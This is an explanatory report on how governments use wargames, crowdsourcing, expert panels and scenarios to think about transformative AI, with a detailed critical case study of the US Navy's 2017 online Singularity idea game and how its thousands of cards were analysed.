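# Games, crowdsourcing and expert elicitation in government foresight about transformative AI

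## Why governments use games and panels to think about advanced AI

Foresight is the organised exploration of several possible futures to prepare decisions, without claiming to know which will occur. Armed forces, ministries and the research bodies that advise them have practised it since the Cold War, and some of them now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI). Officials who study road deaths or inflation can work from records, but machines have never outdone people at most mental work, so there are no records of such a period to study. The organisers of foresight exercises therefore ask people to suppose that one is under way, and collect what they suggest, decide, estimate or imagine.

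Brammer, Vora and colleagues designed a foresight game at Google DeepMind. Their article about it, *Science 2030*, describes foresight as the ability to identify, assess and prepare for divergent scenarios. An organisation can do this well without correctly predicting which scenario will occur.

Transformative AI is AI whose effects on society would be comparable to those of the industrial revolution, whatever kind of machine caused them. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) proposes three levels of such change, with historical examples for each, and speaks only of potential because nobody can say in advance how much change a given kind of system will cause. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by ability, as AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks, though this definition is disputed. Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*,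 which introduces a programme at the American research organisation RAND, call the threshold unknown and potentially unknowable. A system could meet one definition without meeting the other, although writers often treat the two terms as one. For example, a system that only designed new materials might remake an economy without being general, while a general system might change little if it cost more to run than the people it could replace.

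### What the participants produce

Foresight methods differ in what they produce, which may be ideas, decisions, probabilities or stories. They look similar from outside because they all involve people discussing the future, in person or online. The differences are easier to see when the methods are applied to the same question, such as how a navy should prepare for machines more capable than its officers.

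Crowdsourcing collects ideas through an open call to many people. The US Navy's online Singularity game, for example, drew many suggestions in 2017 about training, command, procurement and other subjects. Participants in an open call choose to take part, so a count of their suggestions shows what interested them. People tend to read the results as a survey, but a survey puts the same questions to a sample chosen to represent a population. In crowdsourcing, one unusual suggestion from a junior sailor may be more useful than a hundred that repeat each other.

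In a serious game, players make decisions within set rules and roles, for learning, research or planning rather than entertainment. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) still recommends fun, because players who enjoy themselves engage more and learn more. A wargame is a military serious game, which the Ministry defines as a model of warfare, built on a scenario, in which events shape the players' decisions and the decisions shape events. The Ministry preferred this to NATO's older definition, a simulation of a military operation under specific rules and data, because that definition left out the players. Cyber and Specialist Operations Command's *8 facts to level up your knowledge on wargames* (2024) keeps the British definition, and NATO's own wargaming handbook also includes players' decisions among the essential elements.

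A computer simulation, then, is not a wargame, though it may calculate the outcomes inside one. The analyst Peter Perla's definition, quoted in Wargame Developments' *Wargaming*, excludes field exercises because it requires that a wargame involve no activity by actual forces. The term is also used more loosely, as when the Ministry of Defence describes the US Navy's Fleet Problems, which sent real ships to sea between the world wars, as "live wargames".

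A tabletop exercise is a facilitated discussion in which participants respond to an unfolding fictional crisis, and it is the method that people most often confuse with a game. The Ministry distinguishes the two with a test borrowed from the political scientist Rex Brynen, under which a structured discussion has no opponents who act and no actions whose consequences the players must face later. Suppose that admirals hear that a rival fleet now takes its orders from a machine that plans better than any human staff. In a tabletop exercise they discuss their response, and the next piece of news may be the same whatever they decide. In a game another team plays the rival and answers their move. Organisers do not use the terms consistently, so a reader has to check what happened after a move to tell which method was used. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*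 (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "table-top exercises" for RAND sessions in the "Day After" format, each with fifteen to twenty senior officials playing cabinet members. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* calls its sessions both games and simulations.

A forecast states how likely a defined event is by a given date, such as a 15 per cent chance that by the end of 2035 some navy will put a warship under an AI system with no officer in command. Anyone can check later whether the event occurred. To get such probabilities, organisers often use structured elicitation, a fixed procedure for obtaining and combining expert judgements. It resembles an advisory committee, except that the organisers decide beforehand who answers, in what form, and how the answers are combined, so that the most forceful speaker cannot dominate. Unlike crowdsourcing, it uses participants chosen for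 what they know. In a paper for a symposium on long-range forecasting, a RAND staff member observed that some of the advice decision-makers receive rests on solid generalisation, but a great deal of it is "opinion" (RAND, 1967). If opinion will influence decisions anyway, there is reason to collect it carefully.

A scenario is a coherent description of one possible future, which planners use to test their plans. A navy might commission three: one in which machines advise and officers command, one in which an ally withholds its best systems, and one in which progress stalls after the navy has cut its officer training. None of these has a probability attached, and the most common mistake is to read one as a forecast. Scenario reports sometimes encourage this mistake. *AI National Security Scenarios*, which the think tank CIGI published after a day of scenario work with Canada's Privy Council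 Office in spring 2025, urges governments to act at once on the most challenging scenarios, "given their increasing plausibility". That is a claim about likelihood, and it can't be checked against the scenarios because they include no probabilities.

In games, "scenario" also means the fictional situation that players face. RAND's AGI exercises combine the two meanings. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) presents each scenario both as an acute crisis and as a signpost, an observable event that suggests which longer-term future is coming about.

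### Who does what

The sponsor is the senior officer or official under whose authority an exercise takes place, and who sets the problem. The UK Ministry of Defence wants sponsors to keep an open mind, and gives an example from business. The head of FMC Corporation, an American maker of armoured vehicles, commissioned a wargame about a merger with a division of General Dynamics. His team could not reach a deal in the game and found a better partner in another firm. He had them replay it repeatedly with different assumptions, but the result was the same. When he asked why nobody had told him that the merger was a dumb idea, an employee replied that it was because the idea had been his.

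The designer turns the sponsor's problem into a situation, roles and rules, and can unintentionally build in an answer. For example, if the rules overstate a weapon's effect, the players will learn a false lesson about it. The facilitator runs the session and, in some games, also adjudicates, deciding the results of the players' moves. Adjudication may be rigid (based on fixed rules and data), free (based on professional judgement) or a mix of the two. The Ministry warns that an adjudicator can become a "dominant player". This danger is greater with AI than with artillery, because there are no tables of effects for AI systems that do not yet exist.

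Participants supply the ideas, moves, estimates or stories. An analyst decides beforehand what to record, because players quickly forget their reasons, and later works out what conclusions the record supports. Outsiders can rarely repeat that analysis for defence games. The wargame researcher Schneider told the Hoover Institution that academics publish their designs and data so that others can replicate the results, but the US Department of Defense generally does not.

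The Ministry's list of roles ends with the players, but much of an exercise's influence depends on people who read the report without having taken part. A minister or planner who reads that "players chose restraint" needs to know how many players there were, who they were, and whether the rules made any other choice attractive.

### From Prussian maps to oil scenarios

The modern wargame began in Prussia in the 1820s, when an officer named von Reisswitz and his son devised rules for moving troops on a map under an umpire. The chief of the general staff saw the game in 1824 and recommended it to the whole army, and other countries copied it. Such games worked best where players could draw on known quantities. In 1905, for example, Major General Grierson played out a war between Germany and France over five months. The Admiralty had expected to carry the British Army across the Channel in seven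 days. In the game, which took account of the ships available, the crossing took 34 days, and Britain reworked its mobilisation plans.

Nuclear weapons left war planners with few known quantities. In the mid-1950s, two divisions of RAND built rival "Cold War Games". *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) reconstructs their history from the archives. The mathematicians wanted a model that would produce numbers for game theory, but failed because they could not express human behaviour in a usable form. Their game went nuclear several times. In one round, the United States and the Soviet Union opened with hydrogen bombs, and a third player, the Middle East, then occupied both. The social scientists responded with a realistic game of diplomacy that never went nuclear. W. P. Davison recalled that its players felt a "crushing responsibility", and that people who called for bold policies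 in print became cautious when they played. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* argues that the players showed restraint because the game's realism engaged their emotions. That may be right, but mathematicians played one game and social scientists the other, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the design from the effect of the players.

The social scientists' model spread to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the State Department. RAND's *A focus on gaming for research* credits a 1961 game with the idea of the hotline between Washington and Moscow. RAND's own staff were less sure of the method. *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises* (Averch and Lavin, 1964) compared decisions and escalation in games with those in real crises. In the same year, Robert Levine, Thomas Schelling and William Jones argued over the value of crisis games in a series of internal drafts.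 The blog post *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007) recounts that Levine republished the exchange in 1991 because he thought the issues were still relevant.

RAND also developed Delphi, a method in which experts give estimates anonymously and revise them after seeing the group's reasons. Dayé (2018), in *How to train your oracle*, traces it to the early 1950s, when logicians and mathematicians at RAND tested how well groups of experts could predict. INFORMS's *Norman C. Dalkey oversees a Delphi Experiment* describes the aim as consensus, which differs from accurate prediction because a panel can agree and be wrong. Olaf Helmer, one of Delphi's inventors, saw games and panels as complementary. In a 1967 paper quoted in the Institute for the Future's *Our Future History*, he argued that a narrow specialist who has to play against an intelligent opponent must consider matters that would not normally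 influence his opinion.

Scenario planning took its best-known form at the oil company Shell. In 1967 the Shell planners Pierre Wack and Ted Newland joined an exercise about the year 2000 led by Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist formerly at RAND. It produced one scenario of free trade and steady growth and another of shortage, protectionism and government control. Shell finished its first formal round of scenarios in November 1971, according to the Harvard Business Review (2013), and the 1973 set included one in which oil prices spiralled upward. When the oil embargo came that October, Shell (2013) says, its decision-makers "were mentally prepared for the worst".

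It is doubtful that Shell foresaw the price rise, although advocates of scenarios tell this success story more often than any other. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history based on the scenario archives, describes the claim as part of a mythology that Wack and his followers built up. In 1974 the planners were interviewing Shell's managers to bring them away from "the regret of lost circumstances and hurt", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the company was ready. Shell also passed the early scenarios to British and American policymakers to warn them about the oil-producing states.

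### Why AI, and the first doubt

The argument for using these methods on AI starts with the lack of a precedent. In *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020) point out that forecasters can extrapolate from the past when people expect only small changes. They argue that role-play is suitable when large changes are likely, the available choices are poorly known, and the outcome depends on many organisations that are partly in conflict. AI fits that description, and people also dispute what form the change would take. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) distinguishes readings of AI as risk, as transformation and as continuity. The transformation reading draws on the analogy with the Industrial Revolution, and its remedies include retraining, wage insurance and competition policy. A government that adopted it would give its labour ministry priority over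 its navy when choosing participants for an exercise.

Mitre and Predd concede that the timelines, technical paradigms and implications of AGI are all uncertain. They argue for preparing anyway, because a government that assumes AGI will not come risks being "intellectually bankrupt" if it does. That is a good reason to think about AGI in advance, but it does not show that a game or a panel is a good way to do it.

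Participants in these exercises have no experience of transformative AI either, which is a reason to doubt the results. The UK Ministry of Defence cautions that a wargame is only as good as its participants, and that it can show an outcome to be plausible but not probable. Avin and colleagues found that many of their players had some idea of what an American president wants and can do, but not of what the head of an AI laboratory does, even though that job already exists. Wargames can still help players who have no experience with a new weapon. Between the world wars, the German army used them to work out a doctrine for forces it did not have. But its officers had evidence that players in a game set in 2040 lack. They could study the last war, watch foreign armies on manoeuvre, and then test the most promising ideas in the field with substitutes for the equipment they were forbidden to have.

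Participants do know how people and institutions behave under pressure, and some organisers now value the exercises for what they show about that behaviour. Rich Girven, writing about RAND's AGI sessions, describes each run as further data on how humans "grapple with deep uncertainty". This claim is more modest than one about the future of AI, and easier to defend. It still leaves a gap for the navy, because its question is about a machine that plans better than its officers, and the person playing that machine will plan about as well as they do.

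## Crowdsourced idea games and the US Navy's 2017 Singularity game

Participants in an idea game write short suggestions and respond to one another's. Nobody has to play the part of an AI, so the organisers don't need to find someone who can reason like an intelligence greater than their own. In March 2017 the US Navy invited the public to a week-long game about redesigning the fleet for a time when machines have surpassed human intelligence. The game ran on software the Navy had first used in 2011 to collect ideas about Somali piracy.

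### A platform for wicked problems

The software is called MMOWGLI, short for Massive Multiplayer Online Wargame Leveraging the Internet. The Office of Naval Research, which funds science for the Navy, sponsored it. The Naval Postgraduate School in California built it with a design partner, the Institute for the Future. The institute had already run two platforms, Signtific Lab and Foresight Engine, on which hundreds or thousands of people exchanged quick ideas about the future. With MMOWGLI, it wanted players to also turn chains of ideas into plans.

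Don Brutzman of the Naval Postgraduate School explains the choice of piracy as a first subject in a set of slides, *MMOWGLI Game for Crowd-sourcing Counter-Piracy Solutions*. Piracy is a "wicked problem", meaning that the requirements for a solution are incomplete, contradictory and changing, and that solving one part may create trouble in another. Navies, shipping firms, insurers, lawyers and diplomats each dealt with part of it, largely separately. In an anonymous online game, their staff could talk without having to defend an employer's policy or please a superior. The Office of Naval Research hoped for more than 1,000 players. Its director of innovation, Larry Schuette, said in gCaptain's *U.S. Navy Turns Online Gamers* that such threats demanded "truly outlying ideas".

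The game opened on 31 May 2011 to experts and non-experts, military and civilian, according to the Naval Postgraduate School's *NPS Launches Online Wargame Focused on Countering Piracy*. It ran for eleven days, spread over six weeks. Brutzman counts 16,000 sign-ups, 2,200 invitations and 832 players, who wrote 5,142 ideas and 28 plans. In the summer of 2012 the School opened a private version for people who worked on piracy. After forty days it had 115 players and 432 ideas, far fewer than the public game had drawn in eleven days, though it was open to fewer people.

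The Navy later used MMOWGLI for other subjects. Scientific American's *Navy Recruits Players for Online War Game to Tackle Energy Challenges* describes a May 2012 game in which players looked for ways to cut the fleet's fuel use, since ships were exposed whenever they stopped to refuel. CSIAC's *Wargaming at the Naval Postgraduate School* puts the total at several dozen games, workshops and courses.

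Despite its name, MMOWGLI is more like a scored brainstorming session than a wargame. Brutzman calls it a game because players can score points and win, but it is not a wargame in the UK Ministry of Defence's sense because no opponent acts.

### The call to action

In February 2017 the Navy announced a game called "Design for Maritime Singularity", which would call on "the combined imagination of the Navy's members and other public players" (Diaz 2017, *Design for Maritime Singularity*). The game's title is a play on *A Design for Maintaining Maritime Superiority*, the strategy of the Navy's most senior officer. The Singularity, a more demanding threshold than AGI, is a hypothetical event in which machines become more intelligent than people and then design machines more intelligent still.

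The sponsor was Eric Gulovsen, director of disruptive technology at the Office of Naval Research. In a U.S. Navy press release, he said that the Singularity was visible on the horizon but that nobody could see what lay beyond it, and he asked for help from "all walks of life". The Office of Naval Research's *Crowdsourced Collaboration* (2017) again gave a target of more than 1,000 players. Garth Jensen, who led the project, told International Business Times UK, in *The Singularity*, that besides finding solutions he wanted to see what happened when players combined their insights, which might produce a game-changing idea or teach the Navy something about its own habits of thought.

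Jensen and his colleagues Matthew Largent and Rebecca Law published an account of the game in *Unifying Themes in Complex Systems IX* (2018), a conference volume edited by Morales, Gershenson and colleagues. Every MMOWGLI game begins with a "call to action", usually a video, which places players in a situation and leaves the story unfinished so that they can invent the rest. For this game, the organisers made a fictional TED-style talk by a "Dr Lilly Wheeler". *One in a Million* (Bellonio, 2018), a Marine Corps captain's master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, describes the talk in detail.

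Wheeler begins with a curve of computing power, which climbs from the analytical engine to quantum computers and the merging of people with machines in 2040. She then recounts how enthusiasts invented freestyle chess, in which people and computers play as teams, after an IBM computer beat the world's best player. Grandmasters with powerful machines entered one freestyle tournament, but two amateurs with three modest computers won it. Wheeler concludes that people and machines do better together than apart, and that the Navy must learn to blur the line between them.

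The second half of the talk is about organisations and draws on the work of Yaneer Bar-Yam, a physicist who founded the New England Complex Systems Institute. He argues that a hierarchy can handle only as much complexity as the few people at the top can, because every important decision passes through them. Wheeler shows a second curve, on which the world's complexity rises past a flat line marking the most any one person can grasp. She calls this crossing "Singularity 2" and suggests a "hive mind" as the way to survive it.

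Each half ended in a question, and the two questions stayed the same all week. One was "What concepts for human machine teaming might we develop as we approach Singularity 1?" The other was "As complexity rises all around us, what new organizational constructs should we consider?" A writer for a gaming site reported in *Help The US Navy Battle The Singularity In Their New Browser MMO* (2017) that the eleven-minute video had put him to sleep.

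### From prompt to plan

Players registered with a user name, affiliation, location and field of expertise. Each day the game masters, who supervised play, posted a new prompt based on one of the two questions. Players answered with idea cards of at most 140 characters. According to Brutzman, this was long enough to be meaningful and short enough to keep a player to one point.

A card that answers the prompt directly is a level 1 card, also called a seed. A reply to it is level 2, a reply to that is level 3, and so on, forming a branching tree. Players must choose one of four types for each reply. They can counter the idea by opposing it, expand it by giving a fuller version, explore it by inquiring into it, or adapt it for a different use.

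Players earn points when others respond to their cards, but not for writing them. Game masters award badges, for example for answering a certain number of level 1 cards. They can also steer players towards a card by labelling it "super interesting", either because it has attracted many replies or because they like it.

A few chains become action plans. Players usually ask for these plans, but game masters sometimes start one to steer the game. A small group, often including people who wrote the original cards, then works out who would do what, when, where, why and how. Only these authors can edit the plan, but anyone can comment on it and give it one to three "thumbs". According to the *MMOWGLI Flyer*, a leaflet for another of the Navy's games, these ratings and comments earn the authors more points.

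The following invented chain shows how this works. Suppose the day's prompt is how a machine could help the officer on watch. A ship's navigator writes a level 1 card: "Give each watch officer an AI lookout that learns which radar contacts worry her and flags those first." A software engineer counters, at level 2, that the machine will also learn the officer's blind spots and stop showing her the boats she tends to ignore. A retired petty officer expands the navigator's card, also at level 2, by suggesting that the lookout brief the next officer when the watch changes. A student adapts the engineer's objection, at level 3, into a proposal that ships swap lookouts every month, so that each officer works with one trained on somebody else's worries. Another player explores this proposal, at level 4, by asking how the officer would know whose judgement she was getting.

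The navigator, the engineer and the student all score because other players replied to their cards. Nobody replied to the petty officer's card, so he scores nothing, although his suggestion may be the one a ship could use soonest. A game master labels the student's card "super interesting" and invites the players on that branch to write a plan. They propose that two destroyers from one squadron (who) exchange lookouts (what) during their next deployment (when) in a crowded strait (where), because a machine trained by one officer may copy her blind spots (why). A laboratory would compare the contacts each lookout flagged with the full radar recording (how). Other players ask who would be to blame for a collision, and the group revises the plan.

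### Turnout and themes

Players could write cards from 27 to 31 March 2017 and work on plans until 2 April. Largent and colleagues report that 1,272 people registered and 390 played. The Navy's target was 1,000 players, which it passed only if everyone who registered counts as a player. The 390 were unusually active compared with players in two earlier games.

| Game | Players | Idea cards | Cards per player | Action plans | Source |
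|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somali piracy, first round, 2011 | 832 | 5,142 | 6 | 28 | Brutzman |
| Energy, 2012 | 561 | 5,121 | 9 | 37 | Brutzman |
| Singularity, 2017 | 390 | 9,109 | 23 | 45 | Largent and colleagues |

Bellonio gives lower totals for the Singularity game, about 8,000 cards and 42 plans, possibly because she removed redundant material before analysing the data. By the organisers' count, players wrote half of the cards on the first day and began the first plan within two hours of the opening. Only 998 cards were seeds, 609 of them on working with machines and 389 on organisations. The other eight-ninths were replies to ideas already raised.

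The organisers then read all the cards and plans several times, noting themes and outliers. Many answers to the first question concerned things the Navy was already studying, such as swarms of cheap drones and software that sifts intelligence. A small group of answers dealt with medical care on the battlefield. Some players proposed physically merging people with machines, and others suggested ways to fight an enemy's AI, by electromagnetic pulse, by deception, or by destroying its users' trust in it.

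The organisers drew three "design challenges", or topics they thought worth developing, from the answers to this question. The first was a personal assistant, which in some versions would stay with a sailor for a whole career and learn alongside him. The second was the interface between people and machines, with proposals ranging from ordinary speech to brainwaves and telepathy. The third was the use of AI in decisions. Some players wanted a machine to take over minor decisions or to argue against the commander's plan, and one player suggested on a card that it be the commanding officer.

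The second question was about organisations, but all five major themes the organisers list under it are about AI. Players asked, for example, whether a machine could use analysis to come up with something as imaginative as the Doolittle Raid of 1942, in which the United States flew army bombers off an aircraft carrier to attack Japan. They also asked whether AI could have emotions, or the kind of knowledge that people have but cannot put into words. Many doubted that there would be one all-knowing AI. They expected many rival systems, some of which would exist only to keep others in check, and thought this would make the world even more complex.

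Some players did write about the Navy itself, and the organisers drew a fourth design challenge from their cards and plans, which was to treat the Navy as a complex adaptive system. Such a system has no central controller, and its parts adjust to one another and to their surroundings. One card described an organisation that would send resources to a problem as a body sends them to a wound. An action plan warned of a "third Singularity", when a single very large and very capable warship would cost the entire defence budget.

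### Three concepts and no recorded adoption

In August 2017 the organisers held a three-day workshop with the Naval Postgraduate School. They invited 24 people from the Navy's research establishment, other government agencies and the pool of players, and divided them into three groups. Two groups worked on the personal assistant and the decision aids, and the third worked on the Navy as a complex adaptive system. No group worked on the interface between people and machines.

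The first group designed SQUIDS, the Symbiotic Query Universal Iterative Decision System, to connect sailors who have questions with people who can answer them. Each sailor would use it through a personal assistant called VIBRIO, which would learn the sailor's preferences. A central AI would match questions with experts and build a database. SQUIDS would start with narrow technical subjects and then expand to others. The group wanted people to oversee it in case it limited creativity or reinforced bad habits.

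ADAPT, the Augmented Decision Analysis and Planning Tool, was meant for policymakers, senior commands and their planning staffs. A planner would enter a course of action, and the tool would simulate it using intelligence reports, the past performance of both sides and the forces available. It would then show possible outcomes with their probabilities and suggest changes. Once satisfied, the planner would pass the plan to lower commanders, whose more detailed plans would feed back into the assessment.

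The third group called its concept "Mind the Gap". Its members argued that information technology improves exponentially while organisations improve linearly, so the gap between them keeps growing. They proposed studies and prototypes to narrow it. AI might relieve sailors of paperwork, help enforce contract and procurement rules, or spread know-how that is hard to write down.

None of the three concepts depends on a machine more intelligent than its users, so all of them could be useful even if the Singularity never comes. The game was about a break in history, but the workshop mostly produced office software and planning aids. A navy could sensibly want such tools, though they give it little help in preparing for the event that the video described.

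The Navy had suggested in its press release that popular ideas could go on to "further development or adoption". Largent and colleagues conclude only that the Navy and other military organisations can use the results to identify future research programmes. Neither their paper nor Bellonio's thesis records any case in which the Navy adopted an idea from the game. Naval laboratories were already working on several of the themes, so an office may have taken up an idea without crediting the game, but no published record shows this. The game did remain a subject of study. Gulovsen, Jensen and colleagues (2018) presented it to readers of the Military Operations Research Society in *Maritime Singularity Implications Using Game-based Crowdsourcing*, and Bellonio used its cards to test software for sorting ideas.

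### What an open call adds

The argument for an open call is that hierarchies lose ideas. A junior sailor may know what is wrong with a procedure, or a civilian may have solved the same problem elsewhere, but neither has a way to tell the Navy's leaders. Bellonio adds the "wisdom of crowds" argument, that a group can be cleverer than its cleverest member, and gives the example of Threadless, a T-shirt company. Anyone can submit a design, the public votes, and the staff choose what to print from the most popular designs.

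Threadless works because its voters are also its customers, who know better than any designer what they would wear. The same reasoning applies to many of the Navy's internal problems, since sailors know their own paperwork best. When the Navy asked its people how to reduce administrative distractions, it received nearly 1,500 ideas and 91,000 votes, according to a rear admiral quoted by MarineLink. The analogy is weakest for the question the Navy put to the public in 2017, because nobody has experienced the Singularity.

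One can still argue for asking widely when nobody is an expert, because a varied crowd will at least make different mistakes, and the players came from several countries and professions. But the Navy did not test whether outsiders supplied anything that its own staff had missed. It could have compared the cards of naval and civilian players, since all of them had declared an affiliation, or put the same two questions to a group of its planners. Largent and colleagues report neither comparison. Bellonio compared the players who wrote the cards that became plans with those who wrote the rest, but by their badges and the number of cards they had written, not by affiliation.

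The little evidence available suggests modest expectations. The organisers note that much research on AI for intelligence analysis was already under way, and that drone swarms were becoming an expected reality. Brutzman estimates that wargames at the Naval Postgraduate School yield common knowledge 80 per cent of the time, unusual but unusable ideas 15 per cent, and "golden nuggets" 1 to 3 per cent. He offers these figures as a rough characterisation and warns that other people's may vary. If the same proportions held for the Singularity cards, the Navy would have received about 90 to 270 good new ideas. That would be a good result for a week of play if someone could identify them among the other cards.

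The Navy wanted outliers, but MMOWGLI's rules make them harder to find. Players score by attracting replies, and a chain needs a critical mass of interest before it is likely to become a plan. An idea that is far ahead of its readers may get no reply, while a provocative or familiar one gets dozens. Game masters could rescue a neglected card, and the organisers looked for outliers when they read the whole set, but this replaced the crowd's judgement with that of a few insiders. The workshop, where research staff and officials joined some of the players, gave more influence over the ideas to the institution whose blind spots the game was meant to avoid.

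### Answers built into the questions

When play opened, the game masters asked for ideas about how the Navy "might benefit" from both Singularities. A player who thought the Navy would not benefit, or should help prevent the first Singularity, had to start by rejecting the question. The game masters also suggested a solution by asking for concepts of "human machine teaming", just after Wheeler had told a story in which such teams win.

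The chess story is weaker support than it looks because it assumes that people will still have something to offer, which is in doubt. The amateurs won because they and their computers were good at different things, which made the team stronger than either alone. Largent and colleagues describe the Singularity as a world in which the unaided human "may not even be relevant". If a machine were better than people at every part of the task, adding a person would contribute nothing and might slow it down. The organisers chose the story deliberately, as an alternative to what they call a dystopian view.

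The organisers' framing was reasonable, because the Navy cannot decide by itself whether the Singularity happens, and a design exercise has to fix some things in order to explore others. If they had asked only what players thought of superhuman machines, they might have received 9,000 cards with nothing in common. But because the Navy had asked players to write about teaming, the large number of cards in favour of it does not show whether the public, or even the players, thought it the best response to such machines.

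Some players objected anyway. One asked why everybody assumed that a person's capacity for complexity is fixed, the assumption behind Wheeler's second curve. Others attacked the belief, which the organisers labelled "naïve rationalism", that perfect machine logic would improve human affairs. Bellonio found a cluster of cards about weapons, chains of command and kill switches. The organisers recorded most objections as themes, but the workshop groups developed concepts only from the design challenges, which largely took the Navy's premises as given.

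The two questions also led to the same answer. The third workshop group set out to redesign the Navy as an organisation and decided that it should team up with technology, which the first question had already assumed. One of the group's recommendations was that the Navy explain to the whole service the concept of Singularity 2, which the players had learned of from the Navy's own video.

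## How thousands of contributions are sorted into a few findings

One person would need about 76 hours to read the Singularity game's 9,109 idea cards at half a minute each. The organisers read them all, but an admiral deciding what to fund will read only a page or two. Whoever writes that summary needs a rule for choosing what to include, and that rule largely determines the findings because so much has to be left out.

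The invented petty officer's card about briefing the next watch got no replies, so ranking cards by number of replies would put it last. A game master might still select it. A program that compares vocabulary would score it by how its words connect with those on other cards, and in a vote the result would depend on who voted.

### Choice by the game masters

MMOWGLI first sorts cards during play, when a few of them become the roots of action plans. Players request most of these plans, but Bellonio treats the game masters as the ones who pick them. A week after play ends, the game masters go through the posts by hand, merge threads into broader themes and report these to the sponsor. Bellonio considers this manual process slow and prone to error.

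The advantage of the method is that people understand what they read. A game master can recognise a joke, a good idea in clumsy words, or a proposal that the Navy tried ten years ago. But the list of chosen cards doesn't include the reasons they were chosen, so Bellonio tried to infer them from the game's records. She compared the 42 cards that led to plans with the roughly 8,000 others on four measures: the author's highest badge, the author's total badges, how many cards the author had written, and how many cards other players had posted below the card. She concluded that only the last measure set the chosen cards apart. They had an average of 12.26 cards below them, compared with 0.86 for the rest.

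*New Value Metrics using Unsupervised Machine Learning, Lexical Link Analysis*, by Zhao, Zhou and Bellonio, gives the full figures, which contradict her on one point. Players who wrote chosen cards had 5.9 badges on average, against 4.8 for players who wrote other cards. If the two groups were alike, a difference that large would arise by chance about once in 750 comparisons. The game masters award the badges, so they may have favoured players they had already noticed, though keen players may also write better cards.

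The gap in replies is hard to interpret. A plan develops from a chain of cards, so its root card will nearly always have replies, whatever the game masters thought of the idea. Some cards may also have received replies because a game master had labelled them "super interesting".

### Counting replies and votes

A sponsor who distrusts moderators can rank ideas by popularity. The Navy used votes this way to pick the top ideas in the paperwork initiative that MarineLink described. Counting votes takes little work, and anyone can check the total. But votes are good evidence of quality only if people judge the ideas independently, and on an open platform they can often see what others have liked.

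Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, measured how much seeing other people's choices affects which songs become popular. More than 14,000 people could listen on a website to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the titles. The experimenters divided the others at random among eight "worlds". These visitors also saw how often earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song. All eight worlds started with the same songs and no downloads, but different songs became hits. The best songs, judged by the choices of people who saw no counts, seldom did badly and the worst seldom did well, but a song in between could end up almost anywhere. Watts later cited one that ranked 26th among people who saw no counts, first in one world and 40th in another.

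Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, ran a similar test on a news site whose users vote comments up or down. Over five months they gave one false up-vote to each of a randomly chosen set of new comments. The next person to see one of these comments was 32 per cent more likely to vote it up than if it had been left untouched, and its final score was 25 per cent higher on average. A false down-vote had no lasting effect, because later users corrected it. An early up-vote given by chance can therefore raise an idea's score without anyone noticing.

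Writing a reply takes more thought than clicking, so the effect on idea cards may be weaker. But early cards in the Singularity game also had the advantage of more time to collect replies. Cards from the first day, which made up half the total, had the rest of the week, while a card from the last afternoon had a few hours. Zhao and colleagues compare total replies without adjusting for a card's age. Counting only the replies in each card's first 24 hours would have been fairer.

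### Word pairs instead of readers

Bellonio hoped that software could find promising ideas faster than the game masters could, perhaps even during play. She used Lexical Link Analysis, a text-analysis program developed with Navy funding. It needs no training examples of good ideas and does not use votes or replies.

The analyst first puts the cards into a spreadsheet and removes duplicates. A program deletes common words such as "the" and "this", which carry little meaning, and lists the word pairs in the remaining text, such as "data processing". It then draws a network in which each word is a point and each pair is a link.

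Next, it divides the network into communities, or sets of words with many links among themselves and few to the rest. It finds a good division using modularity, which is the share of links that fall inside communities minus the share expected if the links were random. Suppose that a few cards link "drone", "swarm" and "attack" to one another and "kill", "switch" and "authority" to one another, and that a single card links "attack" to "authority". Six of the seven links, or 0.86, fall inside the two communities. If each word kept its number of links but had random partners, the expected share would be 0.50. The modularity is therefore 0.86 − 0.50 = 0.36. Putting all six words in one community would give a modularity of zero.

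Each community is a theme, and the program labels it by how many links it has. Themes with the most links are "popular", those with the fewest are "anomalous", and those in between are "emerging". Zhao and colleagues expect emerging themes to become popular over time, but the label does not measure growth, and Bellonio does not report whether any emerging theme grew during the week. She concentrated on emerging themes because she thought popular ones were too familiar and anomalous ones might be off the subject.

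The software found 19 emerging themes and displayed each as a word cloud, which an analyst then interpreted. One cloud linked "system" to "immune" and "immune" to "latency". The analyst took this to mean that people's immune systems might become dormant as the Singularity approaches, but the players could equally have been comparing a computer network's defences to an immune system. Another theme was summarised as "good game, quantum", where "good game" may just be a compliment between players. Someone would have to read the cards to settle either question, although the software was meant to save people that work.

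### Did the software find the innovative cards?

To check the program, Bellonio counted the word pairs it had identified on each card. She reports that the cards chosen for plans contained an average of 6.38 emerging concepts, compared with 4.44 for the rest, and takes this as evidence that emerging concepts are associated with innovative ideas. However, the table in the conference paper shows that both figures include all three kinds of theme, not just emerging concepts. The ratios below are calculated from the averages in that table.

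| Word pairs per card | Chosen cards | Other cards | Ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomalous | 3.23 | 2.13 | 1.52 | 0.002 |
| Emerging | 2.29 | 1.69 | 1.36 | 0.036 |
| Popular | 0.85 | 0.60 | 1.42 | 0.1 |
| All three | 6.38 | 4.44 | 1.44 | 0.0004 |

The difference in emerging pairs alone is 0.6 pairs per card. More than half of the total difference comes from anomalous pairs, which she left out of her study. Chosen cards also have between a third and a half more pairs of every kind, as one would expect if they were simply longer. A player with a developed idea will tend to write a longer card, which has room for more pairs. Neither the thesis nor the paper corrects for length.

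Bellonio also reports that the program classed 19 of the 42 chosen cards (45 per cent) as emerging, 17 as anomalous and 6 as popular. She does not say what share of the remaining 8,000 cards was emerging. If it was also about 45 per cent, the label does not help a sponsor decide which cards to read.

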